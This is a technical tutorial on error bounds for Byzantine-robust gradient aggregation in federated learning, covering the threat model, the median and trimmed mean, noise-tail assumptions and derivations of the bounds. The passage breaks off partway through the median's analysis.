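# Error bounds for Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning

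## What the server receives and what an error bound must cover

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners, who each keep their own data. Each participating device or organisation, called a client, computes a gradient on its data and sends only that gradient to a central server. The gradient is a vector with one number per model parameter, equal to the rate at which the model's error on the client's data rises as that parameter increases. The server combines the gradients, usually by averaging, and moves the model a small step in the direction opposite to the combined gradient.

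The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether a client computed its gradient correctly. The client may have a software bug, or an attacker may control it. Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way "Byzantine", after the Byzantine generals problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease described in 1982. Here, "malicious client" means the same thing, whatever the cause. A Byzantine-robust aggregation rule replaces the average and limits how far a minority of malicious clients can shift the result. An error bound for such a rule is an upper limit on the distance between the rule's output and the correct gradient that holds at least with high probability.

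### One round of training

The simplest form of the procedure is FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), which comes from federated learning's original paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Suppose there are m clients with n data points each, q of the clients are malicious, and the model has d parameters. One round then runs as follows.

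1. The server sends the current model w, a vector of d numbers, to all clients.
2. Each honest client computes the gradient of the loss at w for each of its n data points, averages these n gradients and returns the average.
3. Each malicious client returns any vector of length d.
4. The server applies its aggregation rule to the m vectors and obtains one vector, g(w).
5. The server replaces w by w − η·g(w), where η is the step size, and the next round begins.

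In FedSGD, the rule in step 4 is a weighted average that gives more weight to clients with more data. If n is the same for every client, this is the plain average. FedAvg, the better-known algorithm from the same paper, has clients take several steps on their own data before they report. If each client takes a single step on its full local data, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD, and the robustness analyses of 2017 and 2018 start from that case.

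### The population gradient and the gradient error

Write f(w; z) for the loss of the model w on a data point z. The population loss is the expected loss over the whole data distribution:

F(w) = E[f(w; z)]

The server needs the population gradient ∇F(w), since following it lowers the error on future data and not only on the data that clients hold. It cannot be computed exactly because the distribution is unknown, but an honest client's average gradient over n points estimates it.

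The gradient error Δ is an upper bound on how far the server's vector lies from this target, in Euclidean distance:

‖g(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ Δ

Even without an attacker, the left side would not be zero, because the nm data points are a finite sample. Δ therefore has to cover sampling error as well as the effect of the attack. Some newer work separates the two. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) requires the rule's output to stay close to the average of the honest clients' vectors. A bound on the output's distance from the population gradient must also include the sampling error of that average.

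The bound must hold for every w at once because clients use the same data in every round. From the second round on, the model depends on that data, so the noise in the gradients is no longer independent of the model. Malicious clients make the dependence worse because they can see the data when they choose their vectors. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) both deal with this by proving that the aggregated gradient is close to the population gradient uniformly over the parameter space. The bound in the 2017 paper has a fixed part plus a part proportional to the distance between w and the best model, so it tightens as w gets closer to it.

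*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) avoids the difficulty by assuming that honest clients draw a new random sample in every round. This assumption suits a data centre with a practically endless supply of data, but the resulting analysis does not cover the error that remains when each client has only n data points.

### What the standard analysis assumes

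Much of the theory assumes that the honest data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every data point on every honest client is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each honest gradient then has the population gradient as its expected value. Honest clients therefore disagree only by chance, which makes a vector far from the others suspicious. Data from two phones with different owners do not satisfy this assumption, and analyses that allow the distribution to differ between honest clients have an extra term in their error bounds. How quickly large chance deviations become rare is a separate assumption, about the tails of the noise.

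Rounds are synchronous, so the server waits for all clients before it aggregates. If a vector fails to arrive, the server replaces it with zero in Blanchard and colleagues' setup and with an arbitrary value in Chen and colleagues' setup. An attacker gains no additional power by sending nothing, because the analysis already allows a malicious client to send any vector.

The fraction of malicious clients, α = q/m, must be below 1/2, because otherwise no aggregation rule can work. If half the clients were malicious, they could compute correct gradients on an invented data set, and the server could not tell which half had the real data.

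The limit on α applies to the clients that take part in a given round, and FedSGD as originally described collects gradients from only a selected fraction of clients each time. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, analyze random participation. If 10% of a large population of clients are malicious and ten random clients take part per round, their binomial approximation implies that at least half of the participants are malicious in about 0.16% of rounds. Over 1,000 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about 80%. Maric and Abbas point out that one such round need not ruin the model. However, the per-round guarantee does not hold in that round, and a bound that assumes a fixed set of participants does not account for this.

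Chen and colleagues assume that the malicious clients know all the data in the system, the program the server runs and even the random numbers it draws. These clients can collude, and the attacker may control a different set of q clients in each round. The attacker cannot tamper with the server or with what honest clients send.

Few real attackers have such knowledge. Islamov and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is "often unrealistic in practice" but keep it because a guarantee against this attacker also holds against every weaker one. Other recent papers, including *ProDiGy* (2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), also make this assumption. However, the resulting worst-case bound may be well above the error that an ordinary attack or a broken phone would cause.

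### Ten clients and one false value

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter, so each gradient is one number. The population gradient is 1.0, and the nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which add up to 9.0. The tenth client is malicious and sends x, so the plain average is (9 + x)/10.

An attacker who wants the server to arrive at −5 solves (9 + x)/10 = −5 and sends x = −59. The server then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, five times as far as it should have moved in the right one. Any other target works equally well. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that multiplies the vectors by fixed non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₘ and adds them up. To force the output u, the last client sends

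vₘ = (u − λ₁v₁ − … − λₘ₋₁vₘ₋₁)/λₘ

and the contributions of all the others cancel. Setting that client's weight to zero would help, but the server would have to know which client it is. Averaging a random subset of the gradients does not help either, as Chen and colleagues note, because their attacker knows in advance which subset the server will draw.

Discarding absurd values such as −59 stops the crudest attack but not subtler ones. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten digits on data spread over 40 machines. Two of the machines had wrong labels (each digit y became 9 − y) but otherwise followed the protocol, and their gradients had moderate values. Test accuracy still fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, while taking the median of each coordinate kept it at 87.2%.

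The median of ten numbers is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth smallest. If x = −59, these are 0.9 and 1.0, and the median is 0.95. If x is a million, they are 1.0 and 1.1, and the median is 1.05. The median stays between 0.95 and 1.05 for every value of x, because the false value can shift the middle position by at most half a place, however extreme it is. More generally, if more than half of the numbers lie in some interval, the median lies there too.

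The median gives less protection as the number of malicious clients grows. Suppose six honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and four malicious clients all send −59. The fifth and sixth values are now 0.6 and 0.8, so the median is 0.7, which is still within the range of the honest values but near its lower end. The error is 0.3, compared with the 0.05 that a single attacker could cause. If five of the ten clients are malicious, the fifth value also comes from a malicious client, and the attacker can again move the result anywhere.

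### The parts of a bound

Most of a typical bound is already visible in this example. For the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each of the d coordinates separately, Yin and colleagues obtain a gradient error of the following form, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor:

Δ ≈ V · ( α/√n + √(d/(nm)) + S/n )

Here V² limits the variance of the gradient at a single data point, and S limits how lopsided the distribution of each coordinate is.

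The middle term is sampling error, which would be present even if every client were honest. It shrinks as the total amount of data, nm, increases, and it grows with the dimension d because each coordinate adds its own error. If all d coordinates are off by e, the whole vector is off by e√d.

The first term, α/√n, is the malicious clients' contribution to the error. They can shift the median only to another position among the honest values. How many places they can shift it depends on α, and how far apart the places are depends on the spread of the honest values, which is proportional to 1/√n because each client averages n points. The term shrinks only with more data per client or a smaller malicious fraction, so recruiting more clients does not reduce it if the same fraction of the new clients is malicious.

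The last term is the bias of the median itself. When a distribution is skewed, its median and mean differ, so the median of the honest gradients differs slightly from the population gradient even with unlimited clients and no attacker. Averaging over n points makes the distribution of each client's gradient more symmetric, and the bias falls as 1/n. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Its bound in the same paper has no such term, but the analysis needs a stricter condition on the noise.

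If V, S and d are all 1, each of 1,000 clients has 100 data points, and a tenth of the clients are malicious, then the malicious term is 0.01, the sampling error is about 0.003 and the bias is 0.01. Doubling the number of clients lowers only the sampling error, to about 0.002. Giving each client four times as much data halves the malicious term and the sampling error, and cuts the bias to a quarter.

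### Where the analysis comes from, and its notation

Statisticians had studied estimation with outliers for decades before anyone applied it to federated learning. One of their methods, the median of means, splits the data into groups and takes the median of the groups' means. In federated learning, the data is already grouped by client, and the new setting adds repetition over many rounds and an attacker who adapts to them.

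In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard and colleagues showed that no linear rule withstands even one malicious client and proposed Krum, which selects the vector closest to its neighbours. In the same year, Chen and colleagues introduced the statistical question of how the error depends on the amount of data and answered it for a geometric median of group averages. Yin and colleagues then analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and asked how small the error could possibly be.

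These papers use the same letters for different things. Blanchard and colleagues use n for the number of clients, α for an angle, F for the aggregation rule, and η(n, f) for a factor in the error bound that is unrelated to the step size. Chen and colleagues use α for a tolerance parameter between q/k and 1/2, where k is the number of groups.

| Quantity | Here | Blanchard and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
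|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | m | n | m | m |
| Malicious clients | q | f | q | αm |
| Malicious fraction | α | f/n | q/m | α |
| Data points per client | n | none (new sample each round) | N/m | n |
| Model parameters | w | x | θ | w |
| Dimension | d | d | d | d |
| Population loss | F | Q | F | F |
| Aggregated gradient | g(w) | F(V₁, …, Vₙ) | 𝒜ₖ(g(θ)) | g(w) |
| Step size | η | γₜ | η | η |
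| Gradient error | Δ | η(n, f)·√d·σ, for the expected output only | ξ₂‖θ − θ*‖ + ξ₁ | Δ for the median, Δ′ for the trimmed mean |

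## Choosing an assumption about honest gradient noise

The constants V and S in the median's error bound describe the noise of honest gradients, which is the difference between the gradient at one random data point and the population gradient. Every error bound needs some limit on this noise. A stricter limit gives a smaller bound, especially if the bound has to hold with very high probability. But if the real gradients violate the limit, the bound does not apply.

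### Four conditions, from weakest to strongest

Let X be one coordinate of the gradient at a random data point, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The weakest of the usual conditions is bounded variance, which limits E[(X − μ)²] and nothing else. For the whole gradient vector it reads

E‖∇f(w; z) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ V²

Bounded absolute skewness is a condition on the third moment. Yin and colleagues define the absolute skewness of X as

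γ(X) = E|X − μ|³ / σ³

and require γ(X) ≤ S for every coordinate. Ordinary skewness has no absolute value in the numerator and is zero for any symmetric distribution. Absolute skewness is never below 1 and is about 1.6 for a Gaussian, so it also rises when a symmetric distribution has heavy tails.

The two strongest conditions limit the moment generating function, which is the expectation of exp(λ(X − μ)) as a function of λ. The variable X is v-sub-exponential if

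E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(v²λ²/2) for all |λ| < 1/v

and v-sub-Gaussian if the same inequality holds for every λ. The exponential gives enormous weight to large values, so its expectation can stay finite only if large values are exponentially rare. The number v sets the scale of the tails and is never smaller than σ. A Gaussian with standard deviation v satisfies the sub-Gaussian inequality with equality.

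Each condition bounds the probability that X is at least t away from its mean. The last column uses σ = v = 1 and S = 2.

| Condition | Limit on the chance of a deviation of at least t | Limit at t = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | σ²/t² | 0.001 |
| Bounded absolute skewness | Sσ³/t³ | 0.00007 |
| v-sub-exponential | 2·exp(−t/(2v)), for t ≥ v | 0.0000006 |
| v-sub-Gaussian | 2·exp(−t²/(2v²)) | below 10⁻¹⁹⁵ |

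Every sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential, and every sub-exponential variable has finite moments of every order. But S can be large even when v is small. For example, suppose the gradient of a parameter for a rare word is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each and 0 otherwise. The noise lies between −1 and 1, so it is 1-sub-Gaussian. Its variance and third absolute moment both equal p, so its absolute skewness S is 1/√p, which is 100 if the word occurs in one data point out of 10,000.

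In the literature on heavy tails, "subexponential" means nearly the opposite. It refers to distributions whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential, such as the log-normal and the Pareto. Neither is sub-exponential in the sense used here for any value of v.

Other conditions fall between these four or are weaker than all of them. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under $\beta$-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) allows tails heavier than any exponential but keeps all polynomial moments finite. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) requires only a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite. Byzantine-robust analyses have mostly used the stronger conditions. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning at Edge*, Tao, Cui and colleagues (2023) write that earlier work assumed sub-exponential gradients,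 bounded skewness and bounded variance of the whole vector, and object that data from sensors, medicine and finance often have heavier tails.

### Bernstein's inequality and the effect of local averaging

An honest client sends an average over n data points, so the tails of this average matter more than those of a single gradient. Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and v-sub-exponential with mean μ, and let X̄ be their average. Bernstein's inequality then states that

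P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(n/2)·min(t²/v², t/v))

The proof shows where the two branches come from. For any λ between 0 and 1/v, Markov's inequality and the definition of v together give

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nλt + nv²λ²/2)

The bound is smallest at λ = t/v². If t < v, this λ is allowed and the bound becomes exp(−nt²/(2v²)), as for a Gaussian. If t ≥ v, this λ is too large, but letting λ approach 1/v gives a bound of at most exp(−nt/(2v)), which falls only exponentially in t. Applying the same argument to negative deviations gives the factor 2.

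The bound switches to its exponential branch at t = v, however many points the client averages, but typical deviations of the average shrink to v/√n or less. With n = 100, the switch happens at ten times v/√n from the mean, and the probability that the average deviates that far is at most 2·exp(−50). For a single data point, deviations of ordinary size already reach the exponential branch.

To see how many points a client needs, set the bound equal to a failure probability δ. As long as n ≥ 2·log(2/δ), the deviation is at most

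t = v·√(2·log(2/δ)/n)

except with probability δ. Suppose this should hold for 1,000 clients and a million coordinates at once, with a total failure probability of 1%. Each single case may then fail with probability 10⁻¹¹, and n = 53 is enough. With only a variance bound, Chebyshev's inequality gives t = σ/√(nδ). For δ = 10⁻⁶ that is 1,000·σ/√n, compared with 5.4·v/√n from Bernstein's inequality.

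These 53 points are enough for one fixed model w, but a bound that holds for every w at once requires a much smaller δ for each one. In Yin and colleagues' theorems, the failure probability is about (nmL̂D)⁻ᵈ, where D is the diameter of the parameter space and L̂ measures how quickly gradients change with w. The client then needs roughly 2d·log(nmL̂D) points to stay in the Gaussian branch. If d = 1,000 and nmL̂D is a million, that is about 27,600 points per client. With fewer points, terms that fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n can dominate. The published bound for the trimmed mean includes such terms in its O-notation, so a reader who applies it to a large network should check their size before dropping them.

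Averaging also makes the noise more Gaussian through the central limit theorem. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) used this argument for minibatch noise, but warned that gradients, especially sparse ones, may have heavy tails. The rare-word parameter has sparse gradients, because a client with 100 data points usually reports exactly 0 for it.

### One coordinate at a time, or every direction

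Yin and colleagues require each coordinate of the gradient to be v-sub-exponential. Chen and colleagues instead require the inner product of the gradient at the best model with any vector u of length 1 to be sub-exponential, with the same scale for every u. They add a similar condition on how the gradient changes away from that model. The analysis of FLTrust, a 2021 method in which the server compares client gradients with one from its own small trusted data set, uses the same kind of condition.

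If the noise has scale at most v in every direction, it also has scale at most v in each coordinate, because each coordinate is a direction. The converse can fail when coordinates are correlated. Suppose all d coordinates have the same noise X, with scale v. The noise along the diagonal direction (1/√d, …, 1/√d) is then √d·X, which has scale √d·v. For a million parameters, this is 1,000 times the scale in each coordinate. Assuming a scale independent of d in every direction therefore excludes strongly correlated noise.

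The stricter condition gives a tighter bound when the bound must cover all models at once. Under the per-coordinate condition, covering all models multiplies each coordinate's error by about √d, and combining the d coordinates into one vector multiplies it by √d again, which produces the factor vd in the trimmed mean's bound. Under the condition in every direction, the proof applies Bernstein's inequality to a finite set of directions and a finite set of models. Both sets grow exponentially with d, but only the logarithm of their size enters the bound, so the total error grows as √d, apart from logarithms. For a single fixed model, both conditions give an error of order √(d/n), apart from logarithms.

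Variance bounds are similarly ambiguous, because they can apply to each coordinate or to the whole vector. Tao and colleagues bound the second moment of each coordinate by a constant, so the expected squared length of the gradient can grow in proportion to d. Treating V as a fixed constant for the whole vector is therefore a stronger assumption than it may seem. The median's bound contains the sampling term V·√(d/(nm)), which grows in proportion to d if V grows as √d.

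### Linear regression as a test case

Yin and colleagues check their conditions on a linear regression problem in which every constant can be worked out by hand. Each data point consists of features x = (x₁, …, x_d), independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a label

y = x·w* + ξ

where w* is the true model and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The loss is (y − x·w)²/2. Its gradient is x(x·(w − w*)) − ξx, and the population gradient is simply w − w*. Because xₖ² is always 1, the noise in coordinate k simplifies to

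xₖ·( Σᵢ≠ₖ xᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*) − ξ )

The terms in the bracket are independent, so their variances add up to ‖w − w*‖² − (wₖ − wₖ*)² + σ². Summing over all d coordinates gives the variance of the vector:

Var(∇f(w; z)) = (d − 1)‖w − w*‖² + dσ²

With d = 100 and σ = 1, the variance is 100 at the true model (V = 10) and 199 at distance 1 from it (V ≈ 14). A constant V for all w therefore exists only if the parameter space is bounded. Yu and colleagues make the same point about linear regression and let the noise limit grow with the gradient.

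For the tail scale, the factor xₖ only flips the sign of a symmetric variable and leaves its distribution unchanged. Each term xᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*) is sub-Gaussian with scale |wᵢ − wᵢ*|, and the squared scales of independent terms add. Each coordinate is therefore sub-exponential with scale

v = √(σ² + ‖w − w*‖²)

and in fact sub-Gaussian with this scale. Unlike V, it does not grow with d at a fixed distance from w*.

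Yin and colleagues also state that the absolute skewness is at most 480, which is a very loose bound. The last line of their proof takes the square root of a ratio that is at most 480, which gives a bound of about 22. A different argument gives a tighter bound: the fourth moment of this noise is at most three times its squared variance, so the absolute skewness is at most √3, or about 1.7. The difference matters in practice because their guarantee for the median requires 0.4748·S/√n to be below 1/2. To meet this requirement, a client would need about 208,000 data points if S = 480, about 440 if S = 22, and three if S = √3.

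Gaussian features change the type of tail. The own term of coordinate k no longer cancels, and the noise becomes

xₖ·( Σᵢ≠ₖ xᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*) − ξ ) + (xₖ² − 1)(wₖ − wₖ*)

The bracket is Gaussian with some standard deviation s and independent of xₖ, so the first part is a product of two Gaussians. Its moment generating function is

1/√(1 − λ²s²) for |λ| < 1/s

and infinite for larger |λ|. A sub-Gaussian variable needs a finite value for every λ, so no choice of v makes the product sub-Gaussian. It is sub-exponential, for example with v = 1.26s. The reason is that a large product does not need an extreme factor. With s = 1, the product exceeds 9 in size whenever both factors exceed 3, which has a probability of about 7 in a million. A single Gaussian exceeds 9 standard deviations with a probability of about 2·10⁻¹⁹. The second part contains a squared Gaussian and has the same kind of tail. The variance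 of the vector is now (d + 1)‖w − w*‖² + dσ².

### Measurements in neural networks

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether real networks satisfy these conditions. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) modelled the noise with stable distributions, which have a tail index between 0 and 2. An index of 2 gives the Gaussian, and any lower index gives infinite variance. They reported heavy tails in all their experiments. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) objected that image data have a limited range, so the variance must be finite.

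Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, repeated the measurement on newer models. At saved points of training, they computed the gradient on each minibatch, subtracted the gradient on the whole evaluation set, and pooled the resulting noise values of each weight matrix into one list. Their estimator uses the fact that a sum of K independent values from a stable distribution with index a is typically K^(1/a) times as large as one value. Adding up the list in blocks of K and comparing average logarithms gives the index:

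1/a ≈ (average log|block sum| − average log|single value|) / log K

For a small image classifier with 2 million parameters, they split all 50,000 training images into 100 minibatches of 500 and repeated the measurement on 20 independently trained models. The index was between about 1.12 and 1.25. For a language model with 287 million parameters, they split 8,192 text sequences into 32 minibatches of 256 and took measurements at eight points during training. The index was near 2 for the attention matrices and between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the matrices that produce the output of each feed-forward block.

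An index of 1.2, if accurate, would rule out all four conditions, but the estimator is reliable only if the pooled values follow one common distribution, and coordinates of a gradient differ greatly in scale. If every coordinate had exactly Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in a tenth of them and 0.01 in the rest, mixed in random order, the formula would give about 1.07 for a million values in blocks of 1,000. Zhang and Lin call their estimate "descriptive". Unequal scales might also explain why *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that larger minibatches barely changed the index, because averaging shrinks all the scales by the same factor. For the median and the trimmed mean, which treat each coordinate separately, a low pooled index is therefore weak evidence against light tails.

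An estimated tail index near 2 does not prove that the noise has light tails. Sums of K independent values with any finite variance grow roughly as √K, so the estimator cannot distinguish sub-Gaussian noise from noise with a finite variance but no finite fourth moment. Resampling from a fixed data set also cannot settle whether the variance is finite. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) shows that, under such sampling, a finite moment of order between 1 and 2 is equivalent to finite variance, and strictly heavy tails cannot occur.

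Other evidence is also mixed. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that a 2020 study found heavy tails in transformers and nearly Gaussian noise in convolutional networks. Zhang and Lin's convolutional classifier, however, has one of the lowest tail indices they report. The 2025 paper also cites later evidence that the optimizer Adam keeps its advantage over plain gradient descent as the noise vanishes, so Adam's success in language models is not a sign of heavy-tailed noise.

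The 2026 measurements agree more clearly on how noise changes with the gradient. Yu and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 models, and Zhang and Lin both found that noise tends to grow with the gradient, as in the regression example. However, it stayed almost constant in some of Zhang and Lin's weight matrices.

For neural networks, bounded variance over a limited region of models is the safest of the four assumptions. The published measurements neither justify nor refute a sub-exponential condition with a small v for every layer. They come from models trained on one central data set, and federated clients may have noisier data.

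### Estimating the constants from sampled gradients

Any estimate of the noise should use data from a source the server trusts, because malicious clients could otherwise make the noise look larger or smaller than it is.

1. Save several models from a trial run, including the starting point, since the noise depends on w. Repeat the following steps for each.
2. Compute the gradient separately for N data points. If memory is short, keep a random sample of coordinates from every layer. Use the average of the N gradients in place of the population gradient. If only minibatch gradients are available, subtract the gradient of a much larger batch, as *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) does when the full gradient is too expensive.
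3. For each coordinate, add up the squared deviations from the average and divide by N − 1. This estimates σ², and the sum over all d coordinates estimates V². For averages over minibatches of B independent points, multiply the result by B.
4. Average the cubed absolute deviations and divide by σ³ to estimate the absolute skewness. The kurtosis, which is the fourth central moment divided by σ⁴, gives a further check. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 9 for a product of two independent Gaussians. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) cautions that a sharp peak in the centre also raises it.
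5. To estimate v, average exp(λ·deviation) over the N gradients for a fine grid of λ. Find the smallest v for which this average stays below exp(v²λ²/2) at every grid point between −1/v and 1/v. This step needs gradients of single data points, because averaging hides the tails.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a quarter and a half of the data. Any finite sample produces some value of v, even if the true distribution has no such v, but in that case the estimate keeps rising as N grows.
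7. Run the same code on artificial noise with known tails. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) generates it as Y·U^(−1/a), where Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and U is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance of a value of at least τ in size is then τ⁻ᵃ for every τ ≥ 1. With a = 3, the variance is finite but no v exists, so the estimate of v should fail to settle.

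If v settles at a small multiple of σ in every layer, the sub-exponential condition is a reasonable choice. If only the skewness settles, the median's conditions fit better. If neither does, the analysis should use only the variance, perhaps with a rule designed for heavy-tailed noise. A handful of unusual data points can determine the whole estimate of V², so it helps to check how much of it comes from the few largest gradients before relying on the variance.

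All of these estimates provide little information about very rare events. If a deviation of a given size never occurs among 10,000 independent gradients, its probability may still be as high as 0.0003 at 95% confidence. The example with 1,000 clients and a million coordinates required a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹ per case, so assuming the sub-exponential condition there means extrapolating far beyond the sample.

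## Deriving the error of the trimmed mean and the median

The trimmed mean and the median both treat each coordinate of the gradient separately, so their analysis can begin with one coordinate at one fixed model w. Let μ be this coordinate of the population gradient. Honest client i sends x̄ᵢ, the average of n independent values with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A malicious client can send any number. The server receives m numbers, αm of them from malicious clients, and uses them to estimate μ.

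Yin and colleagues first solve this one-dimensional problem, then extend the answer to all coordinates and models. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use m = 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with n = 1,000 data points each, σ = v = 1 and a failure probability of 1%. An honest client's average then has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032.

### Three sums inside the trimmed mean

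The trimmed mean sorts the m numbers, drops the βm smallest and the βm largest, and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)m. The server has to choose β at least as large as α. Even then, the rule may keep some malicious numbers, and it always drops some honest ones. The proof therefore starts from the sum of all honest numbers, which Bernstein's inequality controls, and corrects for both kinds of mistake. If every number is measured as a distance from μ, then

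sum of kept numbers = sum of all honest numbers − sum of dropped honest numbers + sum of kept malicious numbers

Let t be an upper bound on the distance between μ and the average of all honest numbers, and let s be an upper bound on the distance between μ and any single honest number. The three sums then have the following bounds.

1. There are (1 − α)m honest numbers and their average is at most t away from μ, so their sum contributes at most (1 − α)mt.
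2. The rule drops 2βm numbers altogether. Even if all of them are honest, they contribute at most 2βms.
3. The rule keeps at most αm malicious numbers, which is no more than βm. Each is at most s away from μ, so they contribute at most βms.

The third limit holds even though a malicious client can send any number. Suppose the rule keeps at least one malicious number. Then it drops at most αm − 1 malicious numbers. But it drops βm numbers at each end, so it must drop at least one honest number at each end. The malicious number it keeps lies between these two honest numbers, which are both within s of μ. The rule therefore drops any malicious number that is further from μ than the furthest honest number.

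Adding up the three limits, dividing by (1 − 2β)m and leaving out the factor 1 − α in front of t gives the bound in Yin and colleagues' lemma:

|trimmed mean − μ| ≤ (t + 3βs)/(1 − 2β)

In the ten-client example from the first section, the nine honest clients sent 0.6, 0.7, …, 1.4, which average 1.0, so t = 0 and s = 0.4. With β = 0.1, the bound is 0.3 · 0.4/0.8 = 0.15. If the malicious client sends −59, the trimmed mean drops −59 and 1.4 and returns 0.95. If the client sends a million, the trimmed mean drops that and 0.6 and returns 1.05. The error is 0.05 in both cases, a third of the bound.

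No other value would do more damage. Raising one of the inputs cannot lower any entry in the sorted list, so it cannot lower the trimmed mean either. An attacker who wants the highest possible result should therefore send huge numbers. If β = α, the rule drops all of these at the top and the βm smallest honest numbers at the bottom. No malicious number remains and only βm honest ones are missing, so the bound shrinks to

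((1 − α)t + βs)/(1 − 2β)

This gives exactly 0.05 for the ten clients. The published factor of 3 allows for a case that never happens, in which all malicious numbers are kept and all dropped numbers are honest and pull in the same direction. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) similarly bounds the trimmed mean of a corrupted sample by a mean of the uncorrupted sample that drops more values at one end than at the other.

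### How the tail assumption enters

Nothing so far depends on probability. The noise assumption is needed only to find values of t and s that hold except with a small probability δ. Giving each of them half of δ and applying Bernstein's inequality yields

t = v·√( 2·log(4/δ) / ((1 − α)mn) )

s = v·√( 2·log(4(1 − α)m/δ) / n )

as long as neither result exceeds v. The formula for t averages over all honest data points, which are 90,000 in the example. The formula for s averages only over the n points of one client, and the additional factor (1 − α)m in the logarithm is there because s must hold for all 90 honest clients at once.

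With the example's numbers, t is about 0.012 and s about 0.145. The bound is

(0.012 + 3 · 0.1 · 0.145)/(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.069

Of this, about 0.054 comes from s and only 0.014 from t. The sharper form of the bound gives 0.031.

The choice of tail assumption matters much more for s than for t. An average over 90,000 points is close to normally distributed for almost any noise with finite variance, but s describes the worst of 90 averages, which is a rare event by definition. If the analysis assumed only bounded variance and used Chebyshev's inequality, t would rise from 0.012 to 0.047, but s would rise by a factor of 29, from 0.145 to 4.2, and the bound would be about 1.65.

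The difference between sub-exponential and sub-Gaussian noise also appears almost entirely in s. For t, Bernstein's inequality stays in its Gaussian branch if the honest clients hold at least 12 data points in total. For s, this requires at least 21 points per client. With 1,000 points per client, both assumptions give the same bound.

With n = 1, they do not. Each client now sends the gradient at a single data point, so s comes from the linear branch:

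s = 2v·log(4(1 − α)m/δ) ≈ 21

Sub-Gaussian noise with the same v gives s ≈ 4.6, and t is about 0.36 in both cases. The trimmed mean's error bound is therefore about 8.3 under the sub-exponential assumption and 2.2 under the sub-Gaussian one. Both bounds exceed the standard deviation of a single data point, so they guarantee little, although the trimmed mean's actual error may be much smaller.

The number of clients also affects s, which grows as clients are added. With 10,000 clients instead of 100, and still a tenth of them malicious, t falls to 0.0012, but s rises to 0.174 because the worst of 9,000 honest averages is further out than the worst of 90. The bound hardly changes, falling from 0.069 to 0.067. With even more clients it would eventually rise, although very slowly.

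The formula for t treats the honest numbers as an independent sample, which is correct only if the attacker picked the clients without looking at their data. An attacker who sees all the data first could take over the ten clients with the lowest values, and the average of the remaining 90 would then be too high. To cover this case, the proof can start from the numbers that all 100 clients would have sent if they were honest. The values that the attacker replaced then form a fourth sum, of at most βms, and the bound becomes (t + 4βs)/(1 − 2β), where t and s now cover all m clients. In the example this is about 0.087.

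### The median and the middle of the distribution

The median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible β. The bound above becomes useless as β approaches 1/2 because its denominator goes to zero, so bounding the median's error requires a separate argument.

The simplest derivation uses the fact that the median lies in any interval that contains more than half of the numbers. Most honest averages lie within a few multiples of σ/√n of μ, so the median does too. This shows that the median is robust, but the resulting error bound is only about as small as the error of one honest client, however many clients there are and even if none is malicious. Yin and colleagues obtain a better bound by first calculating how far each source of error can move the middle position in sorted order, then converting these shifts into distances.

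Let G(z) be the share of honest numbers that are at most z, and H(z) the same share among all m numbers. When m is even, we define the median as the lower of the two middle numbers, as in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026). If H(z) is at least 1/2, then the median is at most z. We therefore look for a z slightly above μ where H(z) is certain to be at least 1/2. Three things could make H(z) lower than expected.

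Malicious clients make up a fraction α of all clients, so whatever they send, H(z) and G(z) differ by at most α. If G(z) is at least 1/2 + α, then H(z) is therefore at least 1/2.

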